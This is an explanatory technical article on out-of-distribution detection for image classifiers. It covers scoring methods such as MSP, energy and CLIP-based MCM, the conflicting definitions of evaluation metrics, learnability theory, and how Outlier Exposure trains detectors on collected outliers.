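# Out-of-distribution detectors trained on outliers or with an extra text encoder, and their need for external data

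## Out-of-distribution detection and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model lies outside the kind of data the model learned to handle. Image classifiers need it because their list of answers is fixed. A classifier trained on photographs of ten animals still has to divide its probability among those animals when given a photograph of a truck, and it may well output "horse" with 99% confidence. An OOD detector gives every input a score, and if the score suggests that the input is OOD, the system can withhold the prediction or pass the image to a person. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give medical diagnosis and autonomous driving as applications where this matters, since a diagnostic model without a detector will classify an unknown disease as a known one.

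In-distribution (ID) data are inputs of the kind the model learned to handle, here photographs of the ten animals. OOD inputs are of any other kind. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about forty detection methods on common test sets, formally defines a distribution as OOD if practically all of its probability mass lies in regions where the ID distribution has next to none. Its example is an image of a car, which is OOD for a dataset of animals. For a classifier, whether an image is ID depends on the class of the object, so a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID even if every dog in the training set was in focus. Detectors often misjudge such images. Most of those in the benchmark did clearly worse on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, once Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes to the ID test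 images.

OOD inputs also differ in how hard they are to detect. Far-OOD inputs plainly differ from the ID data, as a truck does when every ID class is an animal. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, as a donkey does when the ID classes include horses but not donkeys. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues count other collections of everyday objects as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. ImageNet has too many varied classes to divide test sets by content, so they sorted them by how badly existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means "measured to be hard", and detectors can be expected to do worse on that group.

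### From raw outputs to a score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. Write $f_i(x)$ for the logit of class $i$ on input $x$, with $K$ classes in all. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The simplest detector uses the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as its score and treats low values as a sign of an OOD input. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced this method and described its main weakness. The softmax's exponential magnifies small differences between logits, so the probabilities are seldom evenly spread, even for meaningless inputs. In the paper's test, a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random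 noise. But a randomly chosen digit image still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time, so MSP works as a detector even where it is useless as a measure of confidence.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced MSP with the energy score, which uses the overall size of the logits as well as the gaps between them:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

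The full formula has a temperature parameter, set to 1 here. ID inputs tend to have low energy, so it is convenient to use negative energy, which is higher for more ordinary inputs. A made-up classifier with three classes shows the difference between the two scores.

| Input | Logits (horse, dog, cat) | MSP | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse | 8, 3, 2 | 0.991 | 8.01 |
| Photograph of a truck | 4, −1, −2 | 0.991 | 4.01 |

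For the horse, the three exponentials are about 2,981, 20 and 7, which sum to 3,008. MSP is 2,981/3,008, or 0.991, and negative energy is the natural logarithm of 3,008, or 8.01. For the truck, the exponentials are 54.6, 0.37 and 0.14, which sum to 55.1, giving the same MSP but about half the negative energy. Every logit is exactly 4 lower for the truck than for the horse, and softmax cancels any amount that all the logits share. The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the negative energy. Both terms are 4 lower for the truck, so MSP stays the same even though negative energy separates the two images. Liu and colleagues show a similar real pair, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number, with softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

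A detector decides whether to accept an input by comparing its score with a threshold. Builders usually set the threshold by running held-out ID images through the classifier and choosing the value that 95% of their scores exceed, which requires no OOD examples. If that value is 6 for negative energy, the system accepts the horse and rejects the truck, which no threshold on MSP could do. It also wrongly rejects about one in twenty ordinary animal photographs, an error rate the builder accepts when choosing the threshold.

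### AUROC, AUPR and the two meanings of FPR95

A detector's error rates change with its threshold, so researchers like a measure that does not depend on the threshold. One such measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, across all thresholds, the share of one group that the detector classifies correctly against the share of the other group that it misclassifies. AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. Swapping the roles of the two groups and flipping the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged.

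AUROC ignores the threshold, so it doesn't measure how hard the threshold is to set. If every ID image scored 0.501 and every OOD image 0.499, AUROC would be 100%, but a tiny drift in the scores would ruin the detector. *Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance* makes this criticism and proposes a measure that penalises poor separation between the two groups.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the proportions of OOD and ID inputs in the test. When OOD inputs are the group to find, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of OOD inputs in the test. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses one OOD input for every five ID inputs in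 its tests, so guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%. If ID inputs were the group to find in the same mixture, guessing would give about 83%.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures performance at a single strict threshold. It has two incompatible definitions because papers disagree on which group counts as "positive".

- With OOD as positive, the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Hendrycks and colleagues use this definition in the 2018 paper on Outlier Exposure.
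- With ID as positive, the threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts. This is the usual definition in work on CLIP, the image-and-text model described below.

The two definitions can give very different values for the same detector. In a test with 100 animal photographs and 100 foreign images, suppose the detector scores 90 of the foreign images as stranger than every animal, and the scores of the other ten are spread evenly among those of the animals. A threshold that catches 95 foreign images also flags about half the animals, so FPR95 is about 50% under the first definition. Under the second, the threshold only has to keep 95 animals and lets in nine or ten foreign images, so FPR95 is about 10%. AUROC is 95% whichever definition is used.

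Published figures for plain MSP on CIFAR-10 look just as inconsistent:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues (OOD positive) | Liu and colleagues (ID positive) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| FPR95 | 34.9% | 51.0% |
| AUPR | 59.2% | 97.9% |

The two teams also used different OOD test sets, so the definitions do not explain the whole gap. Still, the AUROC values nearly agree, while the AUPR values differ so much that they appear to come from different detectors. FPR95 and AUPR values are not comparable across the two columns.

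Methods of the same kind can also define FPR95 differently. Liu and colleagues also train on outliers, but they count ID as positive. OpenOOD v1.5 treats OOD as positive, so its FPR95 counts falsely flagged ID inputs, as in the 2018 paper. Its main tables give AUROC, which avoids the problem. The `detectors` software library labels ID inputs as positive when computing FPR95. Comparing two FPR95 results therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

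The two definitions also require different data for setting the threshold. A builder can use ID data alone to set a threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs, but needs a collection of OOD inputs to set one that catches 95% of OOD inputs. The second threshold will still catch 95% in use only to the extent that the OOD inputs the detector encounters resemble that collection.

Even with one definition throughout, how much a method appears to improve detection depends on the measure. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Liu and colleagues, switching from MSP to energy cut average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised AUROC by only one point. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison, the benefit was uneven. On ImageNet, energy raised far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 89.5%, but near-OOD AUROC stayed at about 76%, and on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10 energy did slightly worse than MSP. Energy is a sensible default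 for far-OOD inputs, but on this evidence it does little for near-OOD inputs.

### How CLIP classifies from class names

Everything so far assumes a classifier that learned its classes from labelled images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which gets its classes from text. One of its encoders turns an image into a vector, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained both together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step, they took a batch of $N$ pairs and adjusted the encoders to raise the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones.

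To turn CLIP into a classifier of ten animals, a user writes ten sentences of the form "A photo of a horse." and passes each through the text encoder. The ten resulting vectors serve as the classifier's last layer. The image encoder then turns a new photograph into a vector, and a softmax takes its cosine similarities to the ten text vectors as logits. Adding an eleventh animal requires one more sentence and no training. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way without using any of its 1.28 million training images. CLIP did much worse on specialised material such as satellite images and tumour slides, which matters when planning a detector for such a field.

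A CLIP classifier is as closed as any other. With ten animal names on the list, a truck still gets the name of an animal. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, built a detector on it called maximum concept matching (MCM), which is in effect MSP applied to the similarities:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

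Here $s_i(x)$ is the cosine similarity between the image and the sentence for class $i$, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which MCM sets to 1. The idea is that an OOD image is about equally unlike all the class names, whereas an ID image is more similar to one of them than to the others. Suppose a horse has similarities of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.20 to three class names and a truck has 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20. MCM gives 0.354 and 0.337. Both are close to one third, the lowest possible value with three classes, but a well-placed threshold can still separate them. Softmax helps here because CLIP's training leaves its similarities close together. It hurt in the earlier example, where ordinary classifier training had already driven the logits apart.

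This kind of detection is called zero-shot because it uses only the names of the known classes and no ID training images. It also changes what OOD means. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as finding images that belong to none of the class names the user supplies. A truck is therefore OOD if the user lists only animals, even though CLIP's pre-training data almost certainly contain many images of trucks. Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with a classifier trained on ImageNet and found CLIP substantially better on far-OOD inputs, with no clear winner on near-OOD ones.

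### Ways of showing a model what to reject

MSP, energy and MCM leave the model unchanged. Other methods give the model something to reject, which usually involves external data, meaning any data used to build the detector apart from the ID training set. Data from earlier pre-training, such as CLIP's 400 million pairs, should be counted separately.

The most direct way to get outliers is to collect a set of real examples for the model to reject. In Outlier Exposure (OE), the classifier learns to give low-confidence outputs on these examples while it keeps learning its normal task. Another way is to make synthetic outliers, either by computing them from the ID data or by generating them with an image model. Lu and colleagues classify synthesis under methods that use only ID data, but one of the methods they list, SHIFT, makes its outliers with CLIP and a diffusion model (a type of image generator),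 which were both trained on very large outside collections. A method can therefore train its detector on only ID data and still rely on tools that were trained on external data.

CLIP makes it possible to describe in text what a detector should reject. CLIPN adds a second, "no" text encoder, trained on a large set of captioned images to represent what an image does not show. A less demanding option keeps the encoders unchanged and adds negative labels, words or phrases for things outside the known classes, as competing answers. If "truck" is listed beside the ten animals, an image of a truck can match that label instead of "horse". Some early CLIP detectors worked this way and assumed that the user could name the likely unknowns. Ming and colleagues designed MCM to work without such names, because in many applications nobody can say beforehand what the unknowns will be.

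## Why a detector may need samples of what it should reject

Ordinary training gives a classifier no information about OOD inputs. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is an average over the $n$ labelled images in the ID training set:

$$L_{\text{ID}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Here $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class $y_i$ of image $x_i$. Two classifiers can produce identical outputs on every training photograph of the ten animals but respond differently to a truck. One might spread its probability evenly over the ten classes while the other outputs "horse" with 99% confidence. Both have the same loss, so training does not favour the cautious one. What a classifier does with a truck depends on its architecture, its starting weights and how the features it learned from animals respond to wheels and metal. These side effects often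 help, or MSP would not work at all, but the loss does not encourage them.

The problem is worse with a single known class. If every training example is "normal", a model that outputs "normal" for every input achieves the lowest possible loss. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes this trivial solution and gives Deep SVDD as a method that can reach it. Deep SVDD trains a network $\phi$ to map normal inputs close to a fixed point $c$, by minimising the average of $\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2$, and treats distance from $c$ as a sign of an anomaly. A network that maps every input to $c$ has zero loss but detects nothing, and Deep SVDD drifts towards this state if trained for too long. Some methods avoid this by transforming the ID images in several known ways and training the model to recognise which transformation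 was used. They need no outliers, but their results depend on the choice of transformations.

OE fills the gap directly by adding a term for the outlier set:

$$L = L_{\text{ID}} + \lambda L_{\text{outlier}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. For a classifier scored with MSP, that term is smallest when the outputs on outliers are uniform across the classes. The two imaginary classifiers would now have different losses if the outlier set contained trucks. If the set contained only furniture, the loss would still not directly constrain the output on trucks, and the builder would have to hope that what the classifier learned from furniture generalized to trucks.

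### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number $x$ and the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1). A builder collects an equal number of outliers and trains a flexible model to tell the two groups apart. With enough data, the model approaches the equal-density rule, which accepts $x$ wherever the ID density is higher than the outlier density.

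Let the outliers come from N(4,1). The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is then

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} = -\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(x-4)^2}{2} = 8 - 4x$$

This is positive for every $x$ below 2, so the detector accepts $x=-6$, although N(0,1) produces a value that low only about once in a billion draws. The detector is also far too confident at $x=-6$, where the odds in favour of ID are about 79 trillion to 1, compared with about 3,000 to 1 at $x=0$, the most typical ID value.

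Now let the outliers come from N(0,25), which has the same centre as the ID data but a standard deviation of 5. The log ratio becomes

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} = \log 5 - 0.48x^2$$

It is positive only when $x$ lies within about 1.83 of zero, so the detector rejects $-6$.

| Outliers in training | Detector accepts | ID inputs wrongly rejected | Training outliers wrongly accepted | Decision at −6 |
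|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(4,1) | x below 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | Accept |
| N(0,25) | x between −1.83 and 1.83 | 6.7% | 29% | Reject |

Both rows use the same ID data, but the choice of outliers determines what counts as unusual. With N(4,1) it is large values, and with N(0,25) it is values far from zero in either direction. The second detector rejects 98.5% of the N(4,1) outliers, slightly more than the detector trained on them, but its wider coverage also makes it reject more ID inputs. Comparing the detectors only by their errors on held-out outliers of the kind each was trained on would favor the first, because its outliers are easy to separate from the ID data.

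An ordinary two-way neural network classifier ends in a linear layer, which accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary in the network's feature space, so the accepted region may extend without limit. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2021) shows this failure on two-dimensional toy data. The paper replaces the linear layer with a function that decreases with distance from a centre, to keep the accepted region compact.

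On photographs, however, Ruff and colleagues found that the ordinary classifier did very well. In their ImageNet test, one class counted as normal and 29 others as anomalies, and the training outliers came from ImageNet classes outside the test. With the full outlier set, the ordinary classifier reached a mean AUROC of 97.7%, against 97.3% for the compact version and 85.7% for the best earlier method. It beat that earlier method with only 64 random outlier images. Performance fell quickly when the outliers were blurred, which supports the researchers' explanation that one photograph contains many examples of what is unusual, from fine texture to overall shape. On handwritten digits, which are simpler images, the compact version did better. The one-dimensional example therefore shows what can go wrong, but it exaggerates how many outliers a photographic detector needs. The ImageNet result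 is also a favourable case, since the training outliers and test anomalies were similar kinds of photograph from the same large collection.

### Estimating how common an input is

A detector can be trained without outliers by estimating the ID density and rejecting any input where it is low, but the estimated density may not be low on the inputs it should reject. A density has to total 1 over all possible inputs, so a model that raises it on ID images must lower it somewhere else, but the training loss does not determine exactly where.

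Hendrycks and colleagues tested this idea with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel of an image from the ones before it and so assigns a probability density to the whole image. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and used the negative log-density per pixel as the OOD score. House numbers from the SVHN dataset look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but the model usually assigned them a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was 15.8%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

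The model separated the two datasets, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 84.2% on house numbers, but would reduce the AUROC on Gaussian noise from 100% to 0%. Someone who had only CIFAR-10 could not tell which direction to use.

Hendrycks and colleagues then fine-tuned the model for two passes over the data with photographs from the web as outliers. For an ID image $x_{\text{in}}$ and an outlier $x_{\text{out}}$ with $N$ pixels each, the added loss was

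$$\max\{0,\; N + \text{nll}(x_{\text{in}}) - \text{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

where nll is the negative log-density. The loss reaches zero once the outlier's nll is higher than the ID image's by at least one unit per pixel. AUROC on house numbers rose to 75.8%, even though the outliers were general photographs, and the mean over eight test sets rose from 65.8% to 83.7%. The detector was still poor at a strict threshold. To catch 95% of the house numbers, it had to flag 87% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99% before. Outliers corrected the direction of the score without making it good enough to use on this pair.

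### What ID data can and cannot guarantee

PixelCNN++ is one model, and a better one might do without outliers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked what any algorithm can guarantee when it trains on ID data alone. They call each possible situation a domain, made up of an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and the proportion in which the two mix. The builder does not know which domain the detector will meet, only a family of domains that contains it. An algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled ID examples and picks a classifier from a set $H$, such as all the functions that a given network can represent. Detection is learnable for the family if some algorithm satisfies

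$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every domain $D$ in it, with $\epsilon(n)$ shrinking to zero as $n$ grows. The risk $R_D$ is the expected loss in domain $D$, which covers mistakes on ID and OOD inputs, so the bracket measures how far the chosen classifier falls short of the best one in $H$. If two domains have the same ID data but different OOD data, the algorithm receives the same kind of sample in both and cannot adapt to the difference.

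Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable for the family of all domains with any $H$ that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. One cause is overlap between ID and OOD inputs. In the extreme case, where the two distributions are identical, the best policy is to accept everything if 10% of inputs are OOD and to reject everything if 90% are. ID examples do not reveal the proportion, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both cases.

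Excluding overlap does not solve the problem. For the family of all domains without overlap, detection is still not learnable under three conditions:

- $H$ has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points its classifiers can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way.
- For every input, $H$ contains at least one classifier that rejects it.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a classifier in $H$ can accept.

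Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. In ordinary supervised learning, this normally guarantees that learning is possible, but in out-of-distribution detection it does not.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives an example in which ID data alone is not enough. Each classifier accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one, and all OOD inputs equal that number. However many ID numbers the algorithm receives, infinitely many candidates for the exception remain, whereas a single OOD example would identify it. This set of classifiers has a VC dimension of only 1, so it is simple enough for supervised learning. The example therefore disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper that detection is learnable whenever $H$ contains a perfect detector and is simple enough for supervised learning.

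Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. The argument about 10% and 90% does not apply to AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of OOD inputs. But if two possible OOD distributions overlap different parts of the ID data, the best ranking of inputs differs between them, and ID examples do not show which ranking to use.

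Learning becomes possible once the builder can rule out enough domains. Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that a sufficiently large network can learn to detect OOD inputs that don't overlap with ID inputs if the set of all possible inputs is finite. Digital images of CIFAR-10's size form a finite set, but it has $256^{3072}$ members, so a guarantee that depends on ever more data means little for a training set of 50,000. Another of their positive results assumes limits, known in advance, on how thinly or densely ID and OOD inputs together cover the input space. It also assumes that $H$ contains a perfect classifier for each domain. These assumptions contain information about OOD inputs, even though the algorithm sees no examples of them.

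The most useful case in which detection can be learned is far-OOD detection, which Fang and colleagues define as every ID input being more than some distance $\tau$ from every OOD input. Garov and Chaudhuri give a simple algorithm for this case that accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects it otherwise. The algorithm never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri also relax the definition of learning to let the number of examples needed differ between domains, and they work out which assumptions are sufficient.

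| Assumption about the data | Learnable from ID data alone? | Can one sample size serve every domain? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of more than a known distance separates them | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the ID or the OOD density changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
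| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID distribution with a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

"No" in this table means that no algorithm works for every domain that fits the assumption, though a particular domain may still be easy. Fang and colleagues warn that overlap may make near-OOD detection unlearnable, and they leave the general question open. The smooth-density row is a partial answer, because it allows ID and OOD inputs to lie close together. A builder would still have to know the limits on smoothness, which are hard to check for photographs.

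### Why many detectors work without outliers

MSP and energy often give good results with no outlier set. This does not contradict the theorems, which concern guarantees for a whole family of OOD distributions, while benchmarks measure only a handful of them. Detectors computed from a finished classifier also rely on assumptions about where OOD inputs fall. MSP relies on unfamiliar inputs producing less confident outputs, and energy relies on them producing smaller logits overall. Distance-based detectors rely on unfamiliar inputs lying far from the training examples. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that this separation may exist in a network's internal features even if it does not exist between the raw pixels.

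How well a detector works depends heavily on what it assumes about outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and house numbers as the outliers, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUROC of 91.8% for a classifier scored with MSP and 15.8% for PixelCNN++, neither of which had trained on outliers. House numbers tend to lower a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence, but they do not have a low density under PixelCNN++.

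Training on an outlier set also assumes that the model will generalise from the collected examples to the unknown inputs it meets in use. Fang and colleagues (2024) write that OE performs much better than methods without outliers, but they call access to OOD data in training a strong assumption and leave it out of their theory. Their theorems prove that ID examples need to be combined with some further information or assumption about OOD inputs. An outlier set can provide this, but so can a known gap between ID and OOD inputs, so the theorems do not prove that a builder must collect outliers.

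### Three senses of "require"

Claims that a detector does or does not require external data often mean different things.

OE needs a set of outliers because its training objective includes a term, $L_{\text{outlier}}$, that is computed on them. This does not show that every good detector needs outliers. The builder can compute the outliers from the ID images, in which case the method may use no external data.

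Results are worse without outliers, but how much worse has to be measured for each task. In the 2018 experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, outlier exposure (OE) raised the AUROC of maximum softmax probability (MSP) from 64.9% to 92.2% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For a classifier of house numbers, MSP already reached 98.0% without outliers, which left little room for improvement. These gains are relative to MSP, the simplest baseline, so they probably overstate the advantage over the best detectors that use no outliers. A builder can start with one of those detectors, test it on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs like those expected in use, and collect outliers if it makes too many errors. The test also needs OOD examples, but the builder does not have to train on them.

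A pre-trained model already supplies outside knowledge. MCM needs no outliers, but it relies on what CLIP learned in pre-training. The survey by Salehi and colleagues also lists detectors built on pre-trained networks, including MOS and Multi-KD. "No external data" can fairly describe the work left after downloading such a network, but the detector still depends on more than the ID data. To find out how much the pre-training contributes, a researcher could train the same architecture from scratch on the ID data and compare the two detectors. The contribution matters most in specialised fields such as tumour slides, where CLIP is weak and a builder cannot assume that its pre-training will make up for a missing outlier set.

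## Fine-tuning a classifier on collected outliers

Outlier Exposure usually starts from a classifier that already works. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for 100 epochs (passes through the ID training set) in the ordinary way, then trained a copy of it for ten more epochs with outliers added. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web photographs, and needed no labels. Each step of the extra training runs as follows:

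1. Draw a batch of labelled ID images and a batch of outliers.
2. Run both batches through the network and compute the ordinary cross-entropy on the ID images.
3. For each outlier, compute the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes and the network's output.
4. Multiply the average outlier loss by $\lambda$, add it to the ID loss, and adjust all the network's weights to reduce the total.

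For $n$ ID images $x_i$ with correct classes $y_i$, and $m$ outliers $x'_j$, the total is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x'_j)\right]$$

Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values using artificial OOD inputs, such as noise, blends of two ID images, and ID images cut into 16 patches and shuffled, so tuning $\lambda$ required no examples of the inputs in the final tests. They fine-tuned most of the image classifiers for ten epochs, a large scene classifier for five, and the text classifiers for two. Liu and colleagues, who copied the CIFAR settings, used batches of 128 ID images and 256 outliers. With these batches, ten epochs over CIFAR's 50,000 training images use about a million outliers.

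### One step in numbers

Take a classifier with three classes (horse, dog, cat) and an outlier, a truck, for which it outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The outlier loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.05 + \ln 0.05) = 2.03$$

The loss is lowest, at $\ln 3 = 1.10$, when all three probabilities are one third. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1/K$, so the gradients are 0.567 for horse and −0.283 for each of the others. Multiplying by $\lambda = 0.5$ halves them. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the horse logit falls and the other two rise. If the logits could move freely with a step size of 1, the probability of "horse" would drop from 0.90 to about 0.85. In a real network, the step changes weights that also process the ID images, and the ID loss has to correct any errors this causes in their predictions.

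The three gradients add up to zero because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output. Logits of (5, 5, 5) and (0, 0, 0) both give a uniform output and the minimum loss, although their negative energies are 6.10 and 1.10. OE therefore constrains the differences between an outlier's logits but leaves their overall level largely unconstrained.

### The optimum

With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best output for each input can be worked out separately. Let $P(k \mid x)$ be the true probability of class $k$ for an ID input $x$, and let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of ID data and training outliers. The part of the expected loss that depends on the output at $x$ is

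$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[p_{\text{in}}(x)\,P(k \mid x) + \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K}\right]\log p_k(x)$$

This is a weighted sum of negative logarithms of probabilities that must total 1. It is smallest when each probability is proportional to its weight. The weights add up to $p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)$, so the optimum is

$$p^*_k(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)\,P(k \mid x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)/K}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

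It helps to write $r(x)$ for $p_{\text{in}}(x)/[p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda p_{\text{out}}(x)]$, which is the probability that $x$ is ID when outliers turn up $\lambda$ times as often as ID inputs. The optimum is then a blend of the correct class probabilities, with weight $r$, and the uniform distribution, with weight $1-r$. Its highest probability, the MSP, is

$$\frac{1}{K} + r(x)\left[\max_k P(k \mid x) - \frac{1}{K}\right]$$

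Suppose an input would be a horse with 99% probability if it were ID, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Its MSP is 0.99 if ID images are 100 times as dense as outliers around it, 0.77 if the two are equally dense, and 0.44 if outliers are 10 times as dense.

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) derived the same optimum and used it to compare several ways of training on outliers. A plain two-way classifier trained to tell ID images from outliers estimates $r(x)$ directly. If the OOD inputs in use resemble the training outliers, no score ranks inputs better than $r$. MSP after OE ranks them differently because it also depends on how clear the class is. An image that is certainly ID but could equally be a horse or a dog gets an MSP of 0.5, while an input that is as likely to be an outlier as not, but would clearly be a horse if it were ID, gets 0.66. MSP therefore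 ranks the second input as more likely to be ID, which is wrong if the training outliers are representative. If they are not, $r$ may be badly misleading, and class confidence is a useful second source of evidence.

In this formula, changing $\lambda$ changes the values of $r$ but not its ranking of inputs, because the ranking depends only on the ratio of the two densities. So no choice of $\lambda$ can make up for an outlier set that lacks the right examples. Where both densities are zero, the loss does not constrain the output.

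Bitterwolf and colleagues show that if the outliers are uniform noise, $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant, so ranking by $r$ is the same as ranking by ID density. A density model that appears to use no outliers thus ranks inputs as if it had learned to separate ID images from noise. This helps explain why PixelCNN++ fails on house numbers, since learning to separate images from noise does little to help a model recognise a house number.

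### What Hendrycks and colleagues measured

The 2018 figures below compare OE with plain MSP. They are false alarm rates on ID inputs when the detector catches 95% of OOD images or 90% of OOD text inputs.

| ID data | MSP | MSP after OE |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% |
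| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts by topic) | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC (questions by type) | 43.5% | 0.8% |

Each figure is an average over several OOD test sets, and the results vary widely among them. The Places365 classifier's false alarm rate fell from 73.7% to 0.1% on computer-generated blobs, but went from 87.3% to 87.5% on photographs from 69 kinds of scene outside its 365 classes. The CIFAR-100 classifier barely improved on CIFAR-10 images, where its rate went from 64.9% to 62.1%. OE can help with near-OOD inputs, since the CIFAR-10 classifier's rate fell from 43.5% to 28.0% on CIFAR-100 images, but the average gain is not a reliable guide to the gain on such inputs.

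Changing the score after OE improves detection further without extra training. Hendrycks and colleagues used the outlier loss itself as the score, with low values indicating an OOD input. This score uses the probabilities of all the classes, whereas MSP uses only the largest. The false alarm rate fell from 38.5% to 33.3% for CIFAR-100 and from 28.2% to 19.6% for Places365.

### The cost to ordinary classification

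Keeping the ID loss in the objective mostly preserves the classifier's accuracy during fine-tuning. The CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate rose from 5.16% before OE to 5.27% afterwards.

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained the same network from scratch with outliers present throughout. Its error rate was 4.26% and its FPR95 was 6.15%, both better than after fine-tuning. They still fine-tuned in most experiments because training from scratch takes more time and sometimes more memory. The gain in accuracy may not carry over to other setups. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a different network for 100 epochs with another outlier set, and OE lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.1% to 94.6%. It also lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and by 0.6 points on ImageNet-200, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. These losses are small, but the two experiments differ in too many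 ways to explain why their results disagree.

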